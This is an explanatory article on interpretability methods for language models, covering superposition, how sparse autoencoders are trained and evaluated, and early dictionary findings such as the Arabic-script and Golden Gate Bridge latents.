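# Sparse autoencoders and contrastive methods for finding and editing features in AI models

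## Activations, directions and features

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, it produces long lists of numbers that people did not design and cannot easily interpret. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Much of this research assumes that a concept ("this text is in French") or a behaviour (refusing a request) corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Sparse autoencoders and contrastive methods are widely used ways of finding such directions. Researchers use both to inspect models, detect unwanted behaviour and change what a model outputs.

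### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each block of the network has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a layer of simple units called neurons, which processes each position separately. Both layers take their input from a running vector called the residual stream and add their output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

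An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation. For a text of a thousand tokens, this model computes about 60 million numbers in its residual stream, counting one activation per layer for each token.

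There is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as the 500th number in the list, to stand for something. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but completely different coordinates. So researchers look at directions instead of coordinates.

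A direction is a vector of length 1 in the same space as the activations. The dot product of an activation and a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it measures how far the activation extends along that direction. For example, the dot product of the activation (3, 4) with the direction (1, 0) is 3. Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the activation's full length, because the two point the same way. Its dot product with (0.8, −0.6) is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, because the two are at right angles.

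### The linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property that the model is supposed to represent. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent features as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and their directions are $W_1, W_2, \dots$, then the activation is

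$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

The hypothesis requires only that features be represented linearly in the activation. The model may still need many layers of non-linear computation to work out, for example, that a sentence is sarcastic.

Some early evidence that models represent properties as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems assigned to words. In these embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. Representing properties this way would also be efficient. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers in its input, so it can extract a property that lies along a direction in one step, while a property stored in a more complicated form would take extra layers to extract.

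The definition of a feature is less clear than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, any property that people can understand, is too narrow because a network might learn a regularity in protein chemistry that no chemist has noticed. They tentatively chose the third, a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, but conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

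Whether researchers find a feature in a model's activations can depend on how they define it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that other researchers had trained on records of Othello games. Those researchers first fitted linear classifiers to the model's activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, and accuracy was only 62 to 75 percent. Alone, this result would have suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. But accuracy reached 99 percent when the classifiers predicted whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

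The strong version of the hypothesis is that all features are directions, and it has counterexamples. In several language models, the days of the week lie around a circle, which takes a plane rather than a single direction, and the numbers that a model adds together lie along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformers, while granting that directions approximate many features well. The weak version is only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that it can't be refuted, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the "some". They propose making each claim about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of texts. This is a good rule, because we can infer very little about deception in one model from evidence that sentiment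 lies along a direction in the middle layers of another.

### Superposition

Features in language models mostly don't line up with individual neurons, although in image models they sometimes do. Neurons at first seemed a better place to look for features than the residual stream, because each neuron applies its own non-linear function to its own number, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) cites a single language-model neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

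The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to unrelated things, such as Korean text and citations, is superposition. The model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A neuron then partly aligns with many feature directions and responds a little to each feature.

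Elhage and colleagues produced the effect on purpose by training tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five, with a final step that sets negative results to zero. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network, without that final step, gains nothing by storing extra features and never does so.

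Suppose a model has two dimensions and three features to store: the text is in French, the text is about law, and the text contains a date. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is to place their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of the directions is then −0.5.

| Active features | Activation | French reading | Law reading | Date reading |
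|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| French and law, each at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three, each at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With French alone, discarding the negative readings leaves 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. With a French statute, French contributes 1 to its own reading and law subtracts 0.5. French lowers the law reading by the same amount, so each feature comes out at half its true strength. With a dated French statute, the three directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of the features. Overlapping directions give accurate readings only when few features are active at once.

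Language probably meets that condition. Any given text leaves out most of the subjects it could cover, and a minor public figure may turn up less than once in a million tokens. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) analyzes how many dimensions are needed to store *m* features when at most *k* are active at a time, with strengths no greater than 1. If every pair of directions has a dot product smaller than ε/*k* in size, the active features together can disturb any reading by no more than ε. Random directions achieve this once the number of dimensions reaches roughly $k^2 \log m$, and Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement does much better if features are read with a dot product. Doubling *k* therefore roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed, while raising *m* from a thousand to a million only doubles it.

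Features can be read from fewer dimensions by searching for the combination with the smallest total strength. The French statute's activation, (0.5, 0.87), also arises from French at 2, law at 2 and date at 1, but the true combination has the smallest total, so the search recovers it exactly. The dimensions required for this kind of search grow only in proportion to *k* (times a logarithm) instead of *k*². However, a layer of a model cannot run such a search in a single step.

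All of this is clearest in toy models, where the researcher chose the features and can check the results against them. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that features would be arranged in the same neat geometric patterns. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, which is the source of much of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders.

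### Two ways to look for directions

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a great many, researchers can try to recover all the directions at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units, or latents, out of a large set. The directions it learns make up its dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions, of which between 80 and 320 were active on an average token. Training uses no labels for what the latents should mean, so researchers name them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

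Contrastive methods start with a chosen behaviour. The researcher collects examples with and without it, such as flattering and frank replies to the same question, and compares the model's activations on the two sets. The simplest way is to subtract one set's average activation from the other's, which gives a single direction for that behaviour. This takes far less work than learning a dictionary of features with a sparse autoencoder, but it will not reveal behaviours that nobody thought to look for.

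### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

Either approach can find a direction that correlates with a behaviour but doesn't help cause it. The standard tool for showing correlation is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled concept. It learns a vector *w* and an offset *b*, and classifies the concept as present when the dot product of *w* with the activation, plus *b*, is above zero.

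A probe that scores well on new texts is evidence that the information is present and that a dot product can extract it, but the probe may have only memorised which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those just as easily. Even if the information is present, the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation along the direction while the model runs, or remove that component, and see whether the output changes as predicted. Altering activations to change the output is called steering.

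Directions that can be used to detect a concept quite often have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover which broader category a concept belongs to in all four language models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions they found had only weak control over the words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features. Editing the features whose directions were closest to the probe's rarely changed the model's behaviour. Selecting features by how strongly they were active as well as by their direction changed it nearly three times as often, though still only 17.6 percent of the time.

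Activations can also affect a model's output when probes can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies an image model that counts objects. The model's middle-layer activations at the objects' positions affected the count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but altering these activations did not affect the count, presumably because the model had already moved the answer elsewhere.

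The best vector for detecting a feature generally differs from the best vector for inserting it, partly for geometrical reasons. Garg and colleagues give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not at right angles. Let cat be (1, 0) and happy be (0.6, 0.8). Using cat's own direction to detect cat adds 0.6 to the reading for every happy text. The vector (1, −0.75) detects cat perfectly, giving 1 for cat and 0 for happy, but adding it to an activation would insert something other than cat. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the same point more abstractly. It explains that the two kinds of vector transform differently when the coordinates change, and look interchangeable only because computers store both as lists of equal length.

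Intervention is the better of the two kinds of evidence for a causal claim, but it isn't conclusive. Adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction to a model's activations will change its output, possibly through a mechanism the model never uses otherwise. The evidence is stronger when adding a modest multiple produces the behaviour, removing the direction suppresses it, and the rest of the output stays coherent.

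Researchers who accept all this still disagree about what to do next. Some think dictionaries find the model's own features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives this view a mathematical form: if activations really are sparse sums of well-separated directions, and the features occur in enough combinations, then no other exact dictionary describes every activation with fewer active features, and any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many. On this view, the model has a correct set of features, and larger dictionaries get closer to it. Others think researchers should start from the behaviour. Someone who wants to detect or stop flattery already has examples of it, and doesn't need to wait for a complete list of the model's features or hope that flattery is on it. A third group treats both dictionaries and contrastive directions as tools,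 and judges them by whether they help an auditor find a hidden problem or let an engineer change one behaviour without disrupting others.

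## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output through a middle layer. This layer is usually smaller than the input, so the network has to compress. In a sparse autoencoder, the middle layer consists of the latents and is much larger than the input. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations from an already trained language model, whose weights stay fixed.

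### From sparse coding to language models

As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the method builds directly on decades of work in sparse coding, which describes each input with a few elements from a large dictionary. Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang did this for signals in 1993. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned the dictionary from photographs of natural scenes. Its elements were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Choosing the elements for a new image required a search, which later researchers replaced with an encoder that computes the answer in one step.

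Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, date the first uses of sparse autoencoders on language models to 2021 and 2022. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed in 2022 that they could take features out of superposition. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and a group at Anthropic trained them on small language models and got latents that were easier to interpret than neurons. According to Shu and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI were training them on the commercial models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 by 2024.

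### Encoding, decoding and the loss

The researcher picks one layer of the model, runs the model over a large body of text and records the activation for each token. Putting the activations on a common scale before training helps. Gao and colleagues, for example, subtract each activation's average and rescale the result to length 1.

Let *x* be one activation with *n* numbers, and let *m* be the number of latents, which researchers call the width. The encoder computes

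$$u = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad z = f(u)$$

Each latent has its own row of $W_{enc}$. It takes the dot product of that row with the activation and adds an offset, which gives its pre-activation $u_i$. In the original design, *f* is the function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. The result $z_i$ is the latent's strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

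$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Here $d_i$ is the *i*-th column of $W_{dec}$, a vector in the same space as the activations. Many versions also subtract $b_{dec}$ from *x* before encoding.

In the two-dimensional model from the previous section, the directions for French, law and date are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the encoder rows and the decoder columns both equal these directions, the latents are the readings from that section with negative values set to zero. For the French text at (2, 0), the latents are 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly. For the French statute at (0.5, 0.87), they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half the input. The right latents are active, but a single encoding step can't undo the interference between them. Training has to find encoder rows that make such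 errors small on the texts that actually occur.

Researchers usually treat the decoder columns as the feature directions, because the decoder's formula has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. The encoder rows are detectors, which work best when they differ somewhat from the feature directions (see the previous section). Some early sparse autoencoders forced the two to be equal, which reduces accuracy. Gao and colleagues set them equal only at the start of training, then let them differ.

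Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets by gradient descent, many small steps that each reduce a loss. The original loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, weighted by the coefficient λ. Without this penalty, a network with more latents than dimensions could reproduce every activation perfectly and learn nothing of interest. Activating a latent therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the weighted penalty.

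### Side effects of the L1 penalty

Researchers want few latents to be active, but the L1 penalty penalizes the latents' total strength. They use it because the number of active latents doesn't change when one latent's strength drops from 2.0 to 1.9, so a penalty on that number would give gradient descent no signal. Penalizing total strength instead causes two problems.

One problem with the sparsity penalty is that training can reduce it without making the latents any sparser. Halving a latent's encoder row and offset and doubling its decoder column halves that latent's penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and this can be repeated without limit. The standard fix is to hold every decoder column at length 1. An alternative is to multiply each latent's strength by the length of its decoder column when computing the penalty.

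The other is shrinkage. Suppose one feature is present at strength 2, its latent already has the right direction, and λ is 0.4. The latent's strength *z* then minimises

$$(2 - z)^2 + 0.4z$$

Setting the slope, −2(2 − z) + 0.4, to zero gives z = 1.8. A perfect reconstruction, z = 2, has a loss of 0.8, while z = 1.8 gives 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. The penalty lowers every active latent by λ/2, here 0.2, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. A feature at 0.3 drops to 0.1, and any at 0.2 or below drops to zero.

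Gao and colleagues measured this by keeping the same latents active on each token and recalculating the strengths that would give the best reconstruction. With the L1 penalty, the recalculated strengths were higher on average than the original ones. Scaling the strengths up afterwards only partly fixes the problem, because the penalty also affects which directions the network learns.

### Separating detection from strength

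Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced shrinkage to the encoder's doing two jobs, deciding which features are present and estimating how strong they are. Only the first needs a penalty. A gated sparse autoencoder therefore computes two numbers for each latent from the same encoder row $w_i$:

$$g_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{dec}) + b^{gate}_i, \qquad s_i = e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b_{dec}) + b^{mag}_i$$

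The latent's strength is ReLU($s_i$) if the gate $g_i$ is above zero, and zero otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $g_i$, so it no longer reduces the strengths.

An on-off gate also provides no useful gradient, so the loss needs a third term. This term is the squared error of a second reconstruction, which uses the positive gate values as latent strengths and a frozen copy of the decoder. It increases the compute needed for a training step by up to 50 percent. To compensate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders 50 percent more latents. The gated autoencoders still did better on models of up to 7 billion parameters, needing about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

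Because the gate and the strength share a row, the whole arrangement is equivalent to a single encoder with a threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, built that directly, with a function called JumpReLU:

$$z_i = u_i \ \text{ if } u_i > \theta_i, \qquad z_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 2 when its feature is present but can reach 0.5 when the feature is absent. With plain ReLU, removing the false activations requires lowering the offset by 0.5, which also reduces the correct activation from 2 to 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 removes the false activations without changing the correct one.

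The JumpReLU loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. A small change in the threshold $\theta_i$ usually changes neither $z_i$ nor this count, so the gradient with respect to $\theta_i$ is usually zero, and the training code substitutes an approximate one. When $u_i$ is within ε/2 of the threshold, the code sets the derivative of $z_i$ with respect to $\theta_i$ to $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$ and that of the count to $-1/\varepsilon$. Otherwise it sets both to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that, averaged over many tokens, this approximates the true slope of the expected loss. Training raises the threshold when the borderline activations it would remove reduce the squared error by less than λ, and lowers it when they reduce the error by more. An ε of 0.001 worked well across models once the activations were scaled to an average squared length of 1.

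### Fixing the number of active latents

With a penalty, researchers can't tell how many latents will be active until training ends, so they train several autoencoders with different values of λ and pick one. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule, which keeps the *k* largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, with no penalty to shrink the latents' strengths. When they repeated their recalculation test on TopK autoencoders, the strengths showed no tendency to rise.

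TopK uses the same number of latents, *k*, for every token, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this limit by keeping the *B* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *B* tokens. The average is still *k* latents per token, but each token can use more or fewer. On GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Tokens that used very few included the marker at the start of each text, which carries little information.

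The latents active on a token now depend on the other tokens in the batch, which would be awkward when analysing a single text. So after training, Bussmann and colleagues use a fixed threshold instead. They set it by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging over many batches.

The table applies the rules to made-up pre-activations for two tokens and four latents.

| Rule | Token A: 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | Token B: 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
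|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 1, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1, 0.3, 0, 0 |

A JumpReLU autoencoder can also be trained toward a target number of active latents by changing the penalty to λ(L0/target − 1)². In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this penalty to train their autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

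The differences among these later designs are small. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity tested, but it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest setting. It's also unclear whether any of these designs makes latents more meaningful. When five people rated 405 latents from gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders for *Jumping Ahead*, the three designs scored about the same. JumpReLU and TopK also produce a few latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 percent of a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

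### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, address a different problem, called absorption, which a later section covers. In a wide dictionary, a general latent can stop activating on some of its inputs when more specific latents cover them, because activating one specific latent is sparser than activating both. For example, a latent for words that start with S may stop activating on "short" once "short" has its own latent.

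*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) orders the latents and picks a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m$, either fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\sum_j \Big\| x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i \le m_j} z_i d_i \Big\|^2$$

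With sizes of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first thousand latents contribute to all three reconstructions, and the smallest reconstruction has to work without the more specialised later latents. This favours general features early in the order and specific ones later. The rule changes only the loss, so it can be combined with any of the activation rules above, most often BatchTopK. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs find the same general features.

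### Dead latents

Latents often stop activating during training. If a latent's pre-activation drifts below zero for every token, its strength is always zero, and it receives no gradient that could make it active again. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't been active in the last 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of their latents died. Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, and only 12 million were still alive at the end of training.

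Earlier researchers periodically gave dead latents new random weights. Gao and colleagues instead train dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation that the main reconstruction missed, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They use the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and add the squared error of this second reconstruction to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. This method increases training compute by about 10 percent. Combined with starting the encoder rows parallel to the decoder columns, it left only 7 percent of latents dead in an autoencoder with 16 million.

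### Sparsity against reconstruction

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance measures how good the reconstruction is, compared with always guessing the average activation μ:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \mu\|^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average. For a given design and width, a lower L0 nearly always means a lower explained variance. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka autoencoders of 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160M, a small open research model. Their standard versions explained the following shares of the variance.

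| L0 | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 80 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 160 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

On Gemma, using eight times as many active latents recovered about a third of what had been missing. A wider dictionary also helps, because it has a more specific direction for each activation, but better scores on both measures don't ensure better features. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited width could have a latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token, but we would learn nothing about how activations are built up.

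### What the reconstruction leaves out

Making autoencoders larger doesn't seem to eliminate the error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of autoencoders of many sizes trained on GPT-4, and it fitted much better with a term for error that no amount of width removes. The formula puts this remaining error at about 20 percent of the variance with 32 active latents and about 18 percent with 128. Some of it may be noise, and some may be structure that sums of a few directions don't capture, such as the circles and spirals in the previous section.

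Explained variance is also a poor measure of whether the missing part matters to the model. A more direct test replaces the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions.

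The results of this test depend heavily on the measure used. Many researchers report loss recovered, which is 100 percent if the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activations, and 0 if it predicts as badly as with the activations set to zero. Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2 percent. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. They also found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. I would put more weight on the second figure, because it compares the damaged model with one that works.

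Squared error is also biased towards directions in which activations vary a lot. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied this near the end of a network, where a final matrix turns activations into output scores. If the matrix stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the loss on the scores as an equal error along the second. In synthetic data with known features, undoing the stretching before training raised the match between learned and true directions from 0.51 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. When they built the features into the stretched coordinates instead, undoing the stretching made the match worse. The right scale therefore depends on how the features are laid out, which nobody knows for a real model.

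The reconstruction error also complicates editing. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure, which is to change one latent, run the decoder, and replace the original activation with the result. This makes the intended change but also discards everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Adding the error $x - \hat{x}$ back afterwards avoids this loss, but keeps a part of the activation that nobody has interpreted.

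### What training costs

A dictionary of 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B has about 340 million weights in its encoder and decoder. Storing a billion of that layer's activations takes about 4.6 terabytes at two bytes per number, so many researchers compute them during training instead. Running the language model or reading stored activations from disk often takes longer than training the autoencoder.

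Small training runs take little compute. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, used 50 million tokens per autoencoder and needed about 13 minutes on a single H100, a data-center chip. Bussmann and colleagues used a billion tokens, and the autoencoders in *Jumping Ahead*, with 131,000 latents each, used 8 billion. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens and had to split it into 512 parts. For GPT-4, they found that the number of tokens needed for training to settle grows roughly as the width (the number of latents) to the power 0.65. Doubling the width therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens, and each token takes about twice as much compute to process, so the total compute roughly triples. Each autoencoder covers only one place in the model. He and colleagues trained separate autoencoders at three places in every layer of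 two Qwen3 models.

### Training changes in 2026

Two changes from 2026 keep the basic design but are meant to improve the quality of the latents. Brzozowski and Chung began by examining the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder column. In existing autoencoders, these values clustered near 1 and near 0. Latents with values near 1 were more likely to reappear in a second autoencoder (a correlation of 0.65). They also scored somewhat better in automatic labelling (0.32), in which a language model describes each latent and the description is tested on new activations.

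There is a simple reason to expect a value of 1. If an activation consists only of a latent's decoder column, at strength 1, the encoder should read 1. Aligned training builds this in by computing each encoder row from a freely trained vector $a_i$:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i$$

With $a_i$ = (0.2, 0.5) and $d_i$ = (1, 0), the row becomes (1, 0.5), whose dot product with $d_i$ is 1. The row can still tilt away from other features' directions. The "cat" detector (1, −0.75) from the previous section also meets the condition.

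In autoencoders with 4,096 latents and an L1 penalty, aligned training cut the share of dead latents from about 20 percent to nearly zero. It also increased explained variance at the same sparsity and made dictionaries trained from different random starts more similar. The gains persisted at 500 million tokens, but Brzozowski and Chung tested only Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, when few latents were active, standard training was still slightly better at isolating an unwanted attribute, such as gender in a classifier of professions.

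Narayanaswamy and colleagues changed the data instead. They replaced a random 30 percent of the tokens with an ellipsis before running the language model, to break up the word combinations that encourage absorption. With 20 active latents, the score for avoiding absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 out of 100 on Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma, while explained variance fell by less than one percentage point on both. But with 80 active latents, the absorption score on Gemma fell from 99.0 to 97.3. Classifiers trained on the latents also transferred better to unfamiliar kinds of text, by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma, but classifiers trained directly on the activations still did better.

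## The case for sparse autoencoders: what large dictionaries have found

The main argument for sparse autoencoders is that a model may represent things in ways nobody would think to look for, as in the Othello example. An autoencoder learns its directions from the activations alone, so researchers don't have to guess the right concepts in advance. They also have to train the autoencoder only once, and can then often find a direction for a new concept with just one or a few prompts.

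A sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active latents, not to make those latents match human concepts or affect the model's output in a sensible way. If the latents do both anyway, this is evidence that the concepts come from the model and not from the researcher.

### A one-layer transformer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one block and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from its neuron layer, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

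One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25 percent where the latent is barely active to 98 percent where it is strongly active. No neuron responds this specifically to Arabic script, and the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The latent misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which has a latent of its own.

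Bricken and colleagues then trained a second transformer on the same texts from a different random start. Its dictionary contained a very similar latent, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one's. Latents for DNA sequences and Hebrew had equally close counterparts. However, the latents could reflect patterns in the texts and reveal little about what the models learned. To check, the researchers shuffled the weights of the trained transformer and fitted a new dictionary to the shuffled model. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

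Arabic and DNA are easy cases, which the researchers chose because a simple program can recognise them. To judge more typical latents, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered 412 ranges of activation strength, from weak to strong, because a neuron's strongest examples often look consistent even when its weaker ones mix unrelated topics. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The difference is large, but all the ratings came from one person, who helped to write the paper.

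The 4,096 latents scored 79 percent on loss recovered, the measure described in the previous section, and the largest dictionary scored 94.5 percent.

### Automatic labelling

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so researchers have a language model describe them. Bricken and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, in four steps:

1. Collect passages on which the latent is active, from weakly to strongly, and record its strength on each token.
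2. Show these to the language model and ask what the latent responds to.
3. Give the language model this description and some new passages, without the true activations, and ask it to predict the latent's strength on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the true strengths. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the tokens in exactly the right order and around 0 if they are no better than chance.

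Each latent's score came from 60 passages of nine tokens. Claude predicted the activations of latents much better than those of neurons. In another test, Claude used the descriptions to guess which next tokens each latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Descriptions written from a latent's inputs therefore also help predict its effect on the output.

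The scores depend on which passages researchers use for the test. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it scores well if the test mixes the latent's strongest examples with random text, because other uses of "stop" rarely appear in random text. A later section covers how far to trust such labels, including the finding of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

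### Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

The best-known latent, from the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones are on references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It was the most active latent, on average, on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responds to a picture of the bridge, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text.

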